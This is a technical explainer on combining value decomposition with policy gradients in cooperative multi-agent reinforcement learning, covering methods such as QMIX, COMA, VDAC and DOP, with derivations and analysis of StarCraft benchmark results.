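# Combining value decomposition with policy gradients in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

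## What value decomposition and policy gradients each do, and why to combine them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at once and share a single reward, as a fleet of warehouse robots might share one score for orders delivered.

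By about 2018, researchers had developed two groups of methods for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. Value decomposition estimates how well the whole team will do by combining a separate estimate for each agent, so that each agent can later act on its own estimate. Policy gradient methods directly adjust each agent's action probabilities to raise the expected reward. Each group had weaknesses that the other seemed able to fix, and in 2020 researchers began to combine them.

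### The task

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has n agents and a state s, which the agents generally cannot observe in full. At each step, agent i receives an observation o_i that depends on the state and chooses an action a_i. These actions form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n). The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the whole team receives one reward r(s, a).

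A single observation may reveal little, so each agent acts on its history τ_i, the record of its own observations and actions so far. Its policy π_i(a_i | τ_i) gives the probability of each action after that history. The goal is to maximize the team's expected return, where the return is the sum r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Two functions describe how the team is doing. The action value Q_tot(s, a) is the expected return if the team takes joint action a in state s and follows its policies from then on. The state value V_tot(s) is the expected return from s before anyone has chosen an action, which makes it the average of Q_tot over the actions the policies would pick. (Some papers put the agents' joint history in place of s.)

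*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists what makes training cooperating agents harder than training one. Each agent sees only part of the environment. Its teammates are also learning, so the environment keeps changing from its perspective. The agents share a reward, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed. This is the credit assignment problem. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions.

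Most work deals with these difficulties through centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, the algorithm can use the full state and all agents' actions, but during execution each agent must choose its actions from its own history alone. CTDE suits teams that train in a simulator or laboratory, where the full state is available, and then have to work with limited sensors and no radio link.

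### Value decomposition

Q-learning, the method underneath this tradition, learns the value of the best available play. After an agent takes action a in state s, collects r and arrives in s′, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all next actions a′.

The difference between the target and the estimate is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Once trained, the agent acts greedily, taking the action with the highest estimate. For a team, computing the target and acting greedily both require a maximum over every joint action, and at execution the agents would have to find that maximum without seeing each other's histories.

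There are two simple ways out, and Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe what goes wrong with both. If every agent runs Q-learning alone on the team reward, it picks up spurious signals from things its teammates did out of its sight. If one central learner controls everybody, the team can end up with a "lazy agent": one agent learns something useful, the exploration of the other then mostly spoils it, and so the other learns to do nothing. Their own method, VDN, writes the team value as a sum:

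Q_tot(τ, a) = Q_1(τ_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(τ_n, a_n).

Each term Q_i is a utility, one agent's part of the team value. Agents have no individual rewards to learn from, so the algorithm computes the TD error for the sum and backpropagates it to adjust every utility. A utility does not have to be an expected return to be useful, because the agents maximize the sum when each picks the action with its highest Q_i. On a set of two-player maze tasks with small fields of view, VDN did much better than either independent learners or a centralized learner.

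A sum is a narrow class of functions, and VDN ignores the full state even in training. QMIX, which first appeared in 2018, loosens both limits. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the fullest account of it. A small neural network, the mixing network, takes the utilities as inputs and outputs Q_tot, subject to

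∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Raising any one utility can therefore never lower the team value. Non-negative weights in the mixing network guarantee this. The weights come from hypernetworks, which take the state as input and pass their outputs through an absolute value. Using the state to set the weights lets it influence the team value without being restricted to a monotonic effect. If the state went into the mixing network alongside the utilities, Q_tot would have to be monotonic in the state features as well, and there is no reason why it should be. After training, the mixing network is no longer needed, and the agents keep only their utilities.

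Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave a name to the property that VDN and QMIX share. The Individual-Global-Max condition (IGM) holds when each agent's best action under its own utility, taken together, form the team's best joint action:

argmax Q_tot(τ, a) = (argmax Q_1(τ_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(τ_n, a_n)).

If Q_tot is a sum of the agents' utilities, it is clearly highest when each agent takes its own best action. The same is true for a monotonic mixing network. If the agents start from any joint action and switch one at a time to their own best actions, each switch raises that agent's utility or leaves it unchanged, and doesn't affect the others' utilities, so Q_tot cannot fall. The final joint action is therefore at least as good as any other. This means that n small searches, one over each agent's actions, can replace a search over all joint actions, which takes much more computation.

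Rashid and colleagues show the difference between VDN and QMIX with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses which of two games both agents will play. In one, the reward is always 7. In the other, each agent has two actions and the four possible rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 8, with 8 when both agents play their second action. QMIX learned these rewards exactly and chose the actions that lead to 8. VDN, which can only represent the joint value as a sum, estimated the 8 as 6.51 and therefore chose the game with the guaranteed 7. But QMIX cannot fully represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same time. Additivity and monotonicity are each sufficient for IGM but not necessary, so Son and colleagues built QTRAN to cover the remaining cases by replacing the structural constraint with penalty terms in the training loss. Those penalties proved hard to optimise,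 and Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely outperformed independent learners on fairly easy StarCraft tasks.

### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method keeps an explicit policy and nudges its parameters. For one agent with policy π and expected return J, the direction of the nudge is

∇J = E[ ∇log π(a | s) · Q(s, a) ],

where ∇ means the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The first factor points towards making action a more likely, and the second weights that push by how good the action was. In an actor-critic method the policy is the actor, and a learned value function, the critic, supplies the second factor. Nothing here requires a maximum over actions.

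Estimates of this gradient from samples are noisy. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline b(s) from Q(s, a). Doing so leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

Σ_a π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

Any b that does not depend on the action thus adds nothing to the expected gradient, but a good choice of b greatly reduces the variance. The usual choice is V(s), and the difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. The TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s) can replace the advantage.

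Under CTDE the actors choose independently, so the team's joint policy is the product of their individual policies. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives each actor its own gradient term, ∇log π_i(a_i | τ_i), but every term is multiplied by the same team-wide signal. This makes credit assignment difficult. If three agents act well and a fourth's mistake leads to a poor team result, the same negative signal discourages all four agents' actions. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which N agents start by choosing between two actions with equal probability and earn a reward only when all their choices match. The chance that a gradient estimate from one sample points in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5^N.

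Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a separate baseline for each agent. Their method, COMA, trains one critic for the whole joint action and gives agent i the counterfactual advantage

A_i(s, a) = Q_tot(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | τ_i) · Q_tot(s, (b, a_others)),

where b runs over agent i's possible actions and a_others holds what the teammates actually did. In words, it compares the team value of what happened with the average value had agent i alone drawn its action again. The baseline depends on the teammates' actions and not on agent i's, so the argument above still goes through and the gradient stays unbiased. To keep the sum cheap, the critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of agent i, all in a single pass. On StarCraft battles with five marines a side, COMA won 81% of games on average,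 against 71% for a version that used plain V as the baseline.

Lowe and colleagues took another route with MADDPG, which they designed for continuous actions such as forces or velocities. There each policy is a deterministic function a_i = μ_i(τ_i), and the critic shows directly which way to move the action. In a cooperative task, with one shared reward, the gradient for agent i is

∇J = E[ ∇μ_i(τ_i) · ∂Q_tot(s, a)/∂a_i ], evaluated at a_i = μ_i(τ_i).

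The teammates' actions in this formula come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. In a task where a speaker directs a listener to the right landmark, the listener reached it 84% of the time with MADDPG and 32% when both agents trained separately with the single-agent version of the algorithm.

COMA and MADDPG both use a monolithic critic, one network that takes in the state and the joint action and has no per-agent parts.

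### A game that defeats both

Son and colleagues test their method on a game small enough to work through by hand. Two agents each choose A, B or C, once, and the team receives:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A). But if agent 2 is still exploring and plays A with probability p, agent 1 receives an average of 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 from A and −12p from B or C. A is therefore the better choice only if p is above 3/8. An agent that picks uniformly among the three actions plays A with probability 1/3, just below this threshold. With such a teammate, agent 1 averages −5.33 from A and −4 from B or C.

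This is relative overgeneralisation, in which agents avoid the best joint action because their own part of it does badly on average when their teammates are exploring. The effect reinforces itself. As agent 1 plays A less often, A's average payoff falls for agent 2, which then also plays A less often and lowers A's payoff for agent 1. If both had started out playing A half the time, A would have had the better average payoff, −2 against −6, and both agents would have moved towards it.

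Value decomposition fails on this game because its critic learns the wrong values. Son and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX with agents that acted at random, so that every cell came up equally often. VDN valued (A, A) at −5.42 and chose a joint action worth 0. The best-fitting sum ranks each action by its average payoff, so A, at −5.33, ranks below the alternatives, at −4. QMIX valued every cell containing A at about −8, the average of those five payoffs, and also chose a joint action worth 0. IGM held in both cases, so the agents' choices were consistent with Q_tot, but Q_tot itself was wrong.

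A monotonic function that assigns 8 to (A, A) and −6 to every other cell would have had a slightly smaller total squared error than the one QMIX learned (288 against 320), and its highest value would have been at the correct joint action. So QMIX's failure probably came partly from where training converged, as well as from the monotonicity constraint.

The policy gradient also fails here, even with a perfect critic. Suppose COMA's critic matches the payoff table exactly and both agents play uniformly at random. When both agents play A, agent 1's counterfactual advantage is 8 − (−5.33) = 13.33. When the teammate plays B or C, which happens twice as often as A, the advantage of A is −12 − (−4) = −8. The average is −0.89, so the update makes A less likely. Better credit assignment cannot help, because A really is the worse action given the teammate's current policy.

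### What each tradition lacked

The comparisons repeatedly use three sets of tasks. In SMAC, from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a separate agent with only a local view controls each unit in a StarCraft II battle against the game's scripted opponent. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) randomises the team's make-up and starting positions, because fixed sequences of actions could win many of the original battles. The multi-agent particle environments, which Lowe and colleagues used for MADDPG, are simple two-dimensional worlds in which agents move among landmarks, chase one another or exchange messages.

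In the 2020 SMAC results of Rashid and colleagues, QMIX won most often across the 14 scenarios, and QMIX, VDN and even independent Q-learning all beat COMA, a policy gradient method, by a wide margin. Independent Q-learning has no factored critic, so factoring cannot explain the whole gap. Rashid and colleagues attribute the gap to sample efficiency, because Q-learning can reuse old experience, whereas COMA learns only from data that its current policies have just produced.

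Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *DOP*, examined the causes more fully. Training stochastic policies on old data requires correcting for how the policies have changed since the data was collected. The standard correction multiplies one probability ratio per agent, so its variance grows exponentially with the number of agents. An alternative correction avoids the ratios but requires averaging the critic over all joint actions, which is intractable for a monolithic critic when the team is large. They also described the centralised-decentralised mismatch, in which one agent's poor actions lower the shared critic's estimate and disrupt the other agents' updates. In their view, MADDPG left credit assignment largely unaddressed, and COMA's baseline does not extend easily to deterministic policies, which have no action probabilities to average over.

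Q-learning methods had different problems. They need to maximize over actions, which is easy when there are only a few but harder when actions are continuous, because finding even one agent's best action then requires a search. They also have to constrain the critic to make the team's maximum tractable, and the game above shows the harm this can do. Su, Adams and Beling (2020) found in *Value-Decomposition Multi-Agent Actor-Critics* that when they trained QMIX on many games in parallel to speed up learning, it failed to learn policies that won consistently in some StarCraft line-ups.

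Value decomposition and policy gradients can be combined by training actors with a factored critic, meaning a team value that a sum or a mixing network builds from per-agent parts. The actors choose actions without having to maximise over them, in continuous spaces as well as discrete ones. The factored critic is easier to learn for a large team and can give each actor information about its own contribution. Foerster and colleagues tried critics with per-agent factors while developing COMA, but put the idea off because they concluded that exploration, not the centralised critic, was the bottleneck. However, their battles had only three to five units a side, about the size at which a monolithic critic is still manageable, whereas SMAC goes up to 27 agents.

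Methods that combine value decomposition with policy gradients differ in what they factor and in which gradient each actor receives. They can factor the state value V_tot into per-agent parts V_i, the action value Q_tot into utilities Q_i, or the joint policy itself. The gradient can use the same team-wide TD error for every actor, as in the method of Su and colleagues, which factors V_tot. It can instead be a per-agent gradient, which uses only that agent's utility, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, where Q_tot is a weighted sum of the utilities. A third option is a centralised gradient, which comes from the team value with every agent's action drawn from its current policy.

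## Factoring the state value with a sum or a mixing network

Value-decomposition actor-critic (VDAC) applies either VDN's sum or QMIX's mixing network to a critic that does not take actions as input. Su and colleagues, who published it at AAAI in 2021, wanted a method that could learn efficiently from several games running in parallel and still benefit from decomposition. They kept the ordinary policy gradient for the actors and factored only the state value, V_tot.

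### How VDAC works

Each agent runs a recurrent network that takes the latest observation and the agent's previous action as input and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The network outputs the policy π_i(a_i | τ_i) and a local state value V_i(τ_i). The actor and the local critic share every layer except the last.

VDAC-sum adds the local values:

V_tot = V_1(τ_1) + … + V_n(τ_n).

It uses no information beyond what the agents themselves observe. VDAC-mix combines the local values with a mixing network copied from QMIX. Its weights are non-negative, but its biases can take either sign, and a small two-layer network computes the last one from the state. Without its nonlinear activation, the mixing network reduces to

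V_tot = w_1(s) · V_1(τ_1) + … + w_n(s) · V_n(τ_n) + b(s), with every w_i(s) ≥ 0.

The term b(s) makes monotonicity a much weaker restriction here than in QMIX. In QMIX, b(s) doesn't depend on the agents' actions, so the monotonic part of the network has to represent all of their effects. A state value doesn't depend on actions either, so b(s) could in principle represent all of it. VDAC also doesn't need IGM, because the actors sample actions from their own policies rather than choosing them by maximising V_tot.

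In each round of training, the team plays eight episodes in parallel with its current policies. For each time step t, the algorithm adds up the rewards until a later step k and uses the critic's own estimate for what comes after:

y_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−t−1) · r_{k−1} + γ^(k−t) · V_tot(s_k).

This is an n-step return, with n = k − t. The critic's loss is (y_t − V_tot(s_t))², and its gradient passes back through the sum or the mixing network into each V_i and the layers that V_i shares with the actor. The actors then follow

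g = E[ Σ_i ∇log π_i(a_i | τ_i) · A ], where A = r + γV_tot(s′) − V_tot(s).

Some later papers misdescribe VDAC. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (Wang, Deng and Ren, 2025) presents it as a factorisation of Q_tot and states that its linear version gives each agent a gradient from its own action values. VDAC has no such action values. V_i estimates how promising agent i's situation is and cannot rank the actions available there. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which calls VDAC-mix "VMIX", correctly places the monotonicity constraint on state values.

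### Why the factored baseline adds no bias

Su and colleagues extend the single-agent baseline argument to the team by replacing the single agent's policy with the joint policy. The baseline's expected contribution is again zero, because V_tot(s) does not depend on the actions the agents are about to take. The argument holds even if V_tot is inaccurate or not monotonic.

However, the argument covers only one of the two places where V_tot appears in the advantage. The other is the value of the next state s′, which depends on the actions. If the critic overrates some states, actions that lead to them look better than they are, and this error does not average out.

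For example, suppose two agents each see only whether they are at a door themselves, and the team's future reward is 1 if both are there and 0 otherwise. If the four situations are equally common, the best-fitting sum gives −0.25 when nobody is at the door, 0.25 when one agent is and 0.75 when both are. With γ close to 1, the first and second arrivals each appear to be worth about 0.5, but their true values are 0 and 1. VDAC-mix can avoid this error because its mixing network receives the full state. Longer returns also help, since they rely less on the critic's estimate.

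Su and colleagues use the baseline result in a convergence lemma. For a VDAC algorithm with "a compatible TD(1) critic",

lim inf ‖∇J‖ = 0 with probability 1,

so the gradient of the expected return comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again as training continues. They conclude that VDAC converges to a locally optimal policy.

The lemma gives limited assurance about the algorithm used in the VDAC experiments, because it assumes a compatible TD(1) critic. A TD(1) critic learns from complete returns, whereas VDAC's loss allows returns that stop early and use the critic's estimate for the rest. A compatible critic must have a form that matches the policy's, in the standard case by being linear in ∇log π, and a neural network that doesn't take actions as input doesn't satisfy this. A local optimum can also be a poor one. In the payoff table discussed earlier, both agents always playing B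 is locally optimal with a reward of 0, because if only one agent switches to A, the team receives −12.

Partial observability causes a further problem. The lemma follows COMA's convergence proof, which treats the joint policy as a function of the state, although each agent acts on its own history. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) point out that COMA's argument holds only when the environment is fully observable. They prove that a critic that takes only the state as input can bias the policy gradient, by an unbounded amount in the worst case, and recommend critics that take both the state and the agents' histories. They list VDAC-mix among the methods with state-based critics. That seems a little harsh, since its mixing network does receive information from the agents' histories, though only as a single number V_i for each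 agent.

### Does VDAC assign credit?

Su and colleagues call VDAC a credit-assignment framework. Their inspiration is the difference reward, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been had one agent taken a default action instead:

D_i = r(s, a) − r(s, (c_i, a_others)),

where c_i is the default action. Anything agent i does to raise D_i also raises the team's reward. By analogy they require that V_tot never falls when one V_i rises. If the teammates' situations stay the same, an agent that moves into a situation with a higher local value cannot lower the team's value.

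This is a property of the critic, and the actors never receive the V_i separately. For example, in VDAC-sum with two agents, γ = 1 and no immediate reward, agent 1 might move to a better position, raising its local value from 3 to 5, while agent 2 makes a bad move and its value falls from 4 to 1. The advantage is (5 + 1) − (3 + 4) = −1. Both agents receive −1, so the update makes agent 1's good move less likely. The separate changes in local value, +2 and −3, would distinguish the two moves, but VDAC adds them together before the actors learn from them. The documentation of the software library MARLlib has the same mismatch. Its *Advanced Actor Critic Family* page introduces its version of VDAC as an algorithm for assigning credit to different actions, but the formulas below use one advantage for all agents.

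Averaged over many samples, a shared advantage does distinguish between agents, because agent 1's expected gradient reflects only how its own action changes the team's return. This is true of every unbiased policy gradient, factored or not. The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares the gradient from an exact joint critic with the gradient from an exact critic that scores one agent's action, averaged over what its teammates might do. The joint critic's extra variance is at most proportional to n − 1, where n is the number of agents. Subtracting the same state value from both critics leaves this difference unchanged, so a factored baseline does not remove it. COMA's counterfactual baseline does remove the number of agents from the bound.

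Kuba and colleagues show that a baseline b has excess variance proportional to (b − b*)², where b* is the baseline with the least variance. A more accurate V_tot should usually be closer to b* and so reduce noise. But because b* changes with the teammates' actions and V_tot(s) does not, even a perfect V_tot leaves some excess variance.

The one-step game in the payoff table has a single starting state, so VDAC's critic has only one value to learn and can represent it without difficulty. When both agents choose uniformly at random, V_tot = −40/9, or about −4.44. Agent 1's advantage for playing A is 12.44 if agent 2 also plays A and −7.56 if agent 2 plays B or C. The average is −0.89, the same as with COMA's baseline. VDAC's critic avoids the representation error that VDN and QMIX make on this game, but its actors still move away from the best joint action. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit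 Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) describes the same danger in any shared advantage. If two agents explore a joint action with an advantage of −5, each receives −5, even if one of their actions was worth keeping.

So if factoring V_tot improves learning, it must do so indirectly. The critic may become more accurate, which reduces noise in the baseline and error in the value of the next state. The critic's loss also trains layers that the actors use, and in VDAC-mix the mixing network's weights scale that training signal differently for each agent. This could help an agent learn which parts of its observations matter, although it doesn't indicate which action is better.

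### The StarCraft experiments

Su and colleagues tested VDAC on six SMAC maps, with teams of 2 to 24 units, against the built-in opponent at its "very difficult" setting. They trained each method five times, with eight games in parallel, and periodically played 32 evaluation games without exploration. Their measure was the median win rate over the five runs. The methods differ as follows:

| Method | What the critic estimates | Critic sees full state | Advantage |
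|---|---|---|---|
| Independent actor-critic (IAC) | A separate V_i for each agent | No | One per agent, from its own V_i |
| VDAC-sum | V_tot as a sum of V_i | No | Shared |
| VDAC-mix (linear) | V_tot as a state-weighted sum of V_i | Yes | Shared |
| VDAC-mix | V_tot from a nonlinear mixing network | Yes | Shared |
| Naive central critic | V_tot from one network, without parts | Yes | Shared |
| COMA | Q_tot from one network, without parts | Yes | Counterfactual, one per agent |

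The cleanest test of factorisation is VDAC-sum against IAC, because both use the same networks and information. In IAC, each V_i has to predict the whole team's return from one agent's view, whereas in VDAC-sum only the sum of the V_i has to predict it. VDAC-sum finished with a higher median win rate on all six maps, and IAC did not learn to win consistently on any of them. VDAC-sum gives all agents the same advantage, which is odd for a credit-assignment method, while IAC gives each agent its own. The gain from factoring therefore came without individual advantages, which fits the view that a better value estimate was responsible. Both methods share layers between actor and critic, so shared layers alone cannot explain the gap, but the experiment doesn't show whether factoring also made those layers more useful.

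VDAC-sum also matched the naive central critic on most maps, with steadier results during training, even though it did not use the full state. Adding the state in the linear version of VDAC-mix improved on VDAC-sum, and the full VDAC-mix did better still. Su and colleagues take this second improvement as evidence that V_tot should depend nonlinearly on the local values. Since b(s) already lets the linear version represent any function of the state, the nonlinearity probably helped by making the value easier to learn, not by making it possible to represent. All of these ablations keep the monotonicity constraint.

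VDAC-mix had the best results of the actor-critic methods across the six maps. On 8m, where each side has eight marines, attacking the nearest enemy is enough to win, and the methods performed similarly. On 2s3z and 3s5z, which mix two types of unit, only VDAC-mix matched or beat a scripted player that follows this rule.

The naive central critic beat COMA on every map. This doesn't contradict the variance bounds that favour COMA, because they assume exact critics. COMA needs accurate values for actions that the agent didn't take, and Su and colleagues suspect that its critic could not provide them. A state value is easier to learn because it is a single number per state. At least in these battles, the precision of the estimate seems to have mattered more than whether each agent had its own signal.

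The largest margins were over QMIX. VDAC-mix's median win rate was 38 percentage points higher on 2s_vs_1sc, where two units face one stationary defence, and 71 points higher on 3s5z. QMIX could match it on easier maps. Su and colleagues trained QMIX under the same parallel scheme as VDAC, so these margins show how badly that scheme can suit QMIX but are poor evidence about QMIX trained in its usual way. The length of training is also unclear, because they report the QMIX margins at 2 million steps but elsewhere describe the evaluation as running over 200,000 steps.

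Results outside StarCraft were less favourable to VDAC. Xiao, Lyu and Amato (2021), in *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared their own method, ROLA, with both versions of VDAC and with DOP, the method of Wang, Han and colleagues, on four tasks, with 20 training runs each. VDAC-sum did worst, and VDAC-mix learned more slowly than ROLA on all four. In one task, Box Pushing, two agents can each push a box, and the whole team receives 100 as soon as either box reaches the goal, so the shared reward also credits whatever the other agent was doing. Independent actor-critic beat a central state-value critic on this task, the reverse of their order in StarCraft. DOP, with its per-agent gradients, learned from less data than either version of VDAC and varied less between runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its reuse of old experience.

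## Linear action-value critics with a separate gradient for each agent

DOP (decomposed off-policy policy gradients), published by Wang and colleagues at ICLR in 2021, gives each actor its own learning signal, whereas VDAC sends every actor the same one. DOP factors Q_tot, rather than V_tot, into a weighted sum of utilities, and agent i's policy learns only from the utility Q_i. The weighted sum also makes it computationally feasible to train the critic on old episodes, which COMA has to discard.

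### The centralised-decentralised mismatch

A monolithic critic scores the joint action, so the signal that agent i receives depends on what its teammates happened to do. Let τ without a subscript stand for the joint history of all agents. Hold τ and agent i's action fixed, and let the teammates draw their actions from their current policies. Each sample of agent i's gradient is then Q_tot(τ, a) · ∇log π_i(a_i | τ_i). Only the first factor changes with the teammates' actions, so for any one parameter of the policy the variance is

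Var[ Q_tot(τ, (a_i, a_others)) ] · (∇log π_i(a_i | τ_i))², with the variance taken over a_others.

If agent i's teammates are exploring or playing badly, Q_tot can vary widely even when agent i repeats the same action. This makes agent i's updates erratic and its play worse, which in turn disturbs the other agents' updates. Wang and colleagues call this feedback loop the centralised-decentralised mismatch.

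Their account runs two problems together, though. To illustrate the mismatch, they take an agent whose part in the best joint action has a negative Q_tot on average over its teammates' actions, and point out that the agent will play it less often. But that is a fact about the average, and it would remain true if there were no noise at all. (Nor does the sign matter, since adding a constant to every value leaves the expected gradient unchanged.) *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes a different remedy for the mismatch, gives a more exact condition. For each of agent i's actions, average Q_tot over the teammates' policies:

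M_i(τ, a_i) = Σ π_others(a_others) · Q_tot(τ, (a_i, a_others)), summing over a_others.

An agent can favour the wrong action because of relative overgeneralisation, which occurs when the average M_i is lower for the agent's part of the best joint action than for some other action. A linear critic reduces the noise but does not correct a misleading average.

### The critic and its gradient

DOP's critic is

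Q_tot(τ, a) = Σ_i k_i(τ) · Q_i(τ, a_i) + b(τ), with every k_i(τ) ≥ 0.

As in QMIX, small networks compute the weights k_i and the offset b from the state, and the error in Q_tot trains all the utilities at once. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1.

The actors choose the actions, so the utilities are needed only in training and can use information that the agents lack. In the StarCraft experiments, the utilities take the full state as input instead of the agents' histories, a design that Lyu and colleagues warn about under partial observability. Because the utilities already have access to everything that determines the weights k_i and the offset b, a plain sum of such utilities could represent the same functions. The weights and offset may still make training easier.

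To derive the actors' gradient, Wang and colleagues start from the aristocrat utility, a measure of credit that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed in 2002:

U_i(τ, a) = Q_tot(τ, a) − Σ_x π_i(x | τ_i) · Q_tot(τ, (x, a_others)).

This is the same expression as COMA's counterfactual advantage. With a linear critic, the first term is

k_i(τ) · Q_i(τ, a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} k_j(τ) · Q_j(τ, a_j) + b(τ).

In the second term, swapping agent i's action for x changes only agent i's utility. The probabilities π_i(x | τ_i) add up to 1, so the second term is

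Σ_x π_i(x | τ_i) · k_i(τ) · Q_i(τ, x) + Σ_{j≠i} k_j(τ) · Q_j(τ, a_j) + b(τ).

The teammates' utilities and the offset appear in both and cancel, leaving

U_i(τ, a_i) = k_i(τ) · [ Q_i(τ, a_i) − Σ_x π_i(x | τ_i) · Q_i(τ, x) ].

The sum over x is a baseline, so it drops out of the expected gradient. The result is

g = E[ Σ_i k_i(τ) · ∇log π_i(a_i | τ_i) · Q_i(τ, a_i) ].

Agent i's term does not include its teammates' actions. In the VDAC example, agent 1 made a good move and agent 2 made a bad one, and both received −1. Under DOP, agent 1 receives the same signal for a good move whatever agent 2 does.

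How much this reduces the gradient's variance depends on which method DOP is compared with. In a 2020 preprint of the paper, Wang and colleagues find that DOP's gradient has a variance about n times smaller than one that uses the whole of Q_tot, if the weighted utilities are independent and identically distributed. They acknowledge that such assumptions "are quite strong". If the team value is a sum of per-agent parts, the teammates' terms also cancel in COMA's advantage, so with exact critics the two methods give agents the same learning signal. DOP therefore has lower variance than COMA with an exact critic only where the agents' actions interact, and in those cases a linear critic gets the values wrong. DOP also has a practical advantage over COMA, because a factored critic is easier to learn.

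### Training the critic on old episodes

When a critic learns from a buffer of episodes that the agents played with earlier policies, it has to estimate returns under the current ones. Tree backup, a technique from single-agent reinforcement learning, corrects for this difference without probability ratios. Its target averages over all possible next actions, weighted by the current policy, instead of using only the next action taken.

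Write Q_tot(t) for the critic's value of the joint action that the team took at step t, and V_tot(t) for the critic's average over all joint actions at step t under the current policies. The k-step target for the first action is

y_TB = Q_tot(0) + Σ_{t=0}^{k−1} γ^t · c_t · [ r_t + γ · V_tot(t+1) − Q_tot(t) ].

Here c_0 = 1, and each later c_t is the product, over steps 1 to t, of λ times the probability that the current policies would choose the joint action recorded in the buffer at that step. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later steps lose influence. If the current policies would never choose a recorded action, everything after it drops out of the target.

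The expensive part is V_tot. With |A| actions per agent, a monolithic critic needs |A|^n evaluations to compute it exactly. With a linear critic, averaging over a teammate's actions affects only that teammate's utility, so the average splits up:

E_π[ Q_tot(τ, ·) ] = Σ_i k_i(τ) · Σ_x π_i(x | τ_i) · Q_i(τ, x) + b(τ).

This takes n|A| terms. On the StarCraft map MMM, where Wang and colleagues count 20^10 joint actions, the number of terms falls from about ten trillion to 200.

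Tree backup has a weakness of its own, which gets worse with more agents. The probability of a joint action is a product of n probabilities, so c_t shrinks quickly. If five agents each give probability 0.8 to the action in the buffer, the joint probability is 0.33, and after three such steps c_t is at most 0.035. The rewards from later steps then hardly count, and news of a distant reward travels back slowly. DOP therefore mixes in fresh episodes, for which it uses the ordinary TD(λ) target:

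y_on = Q_tot(0) + Σ_t (γλ)^t · [ r_t + γ · Q_tot(t+1) − Q_tot(t) ].

The critic's loss combines the squared errors against the two targets,

L = κ · L_TB + (1 − κ) · L_on,

with κ = 0.5 in the main experiments. Each critic update there draws 32 episodes from a buffer of the latest 5,000 and 16 from a buffer of the latest 32, and the tree backup looks five steps ahead. A periodically updated copy of the critic supplies the values in the targets.

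The actors learn only from the 16 recent episodes. Wang and colleagues derive a gradient for training them on old data, but it contains the same noisy product of probability ratios that tree backup avoids. The full product seems unnecessary because Q_i does not depend on the teammates' actions. If the old policies also acted independently, the teammates' ratios average to 1 and agent i's own ratio would be enough.

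### What the linear critic learns in the payoff game

Take again the game in which (A, A) pays 8, a lone A costs the team 12, and everything else pays 0. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the best additive fit in closed form for data from agents that act independently. Up to constants that cancel in the sum, each utility is the average payoff of the agent's action minus (n − 1)/n of the overall average. For two agents, the fitted team value is therefore

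(average payoff of agent 1's action) + (average payoff of agent 2's action) − (overall average).

Under uniform play A averages −5.33, B and C average −4, and the overall average is −4.44. This gives:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | −6.22 | −4.89 | −4.89 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −4.89 | −3.56 | −3.56 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −4.89 | −3.56 | −3.56 |

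When Wang, Ren and colleagues trained VDN on the game, every entry was within about 0.01 of these values. The fit ranks the best joint action, (A, A), last and underestimates its value by more than 14.

With this critic, DOP trains agent 1 on the value of its chosen action minus the average value of its actions, which is −0.89 for A and 0.44 for B or C. COMA's advantages with an exact critic average to the same numbers, so the two expected gradients are equal even though DOP's critic is badly wrong about the payoffs.

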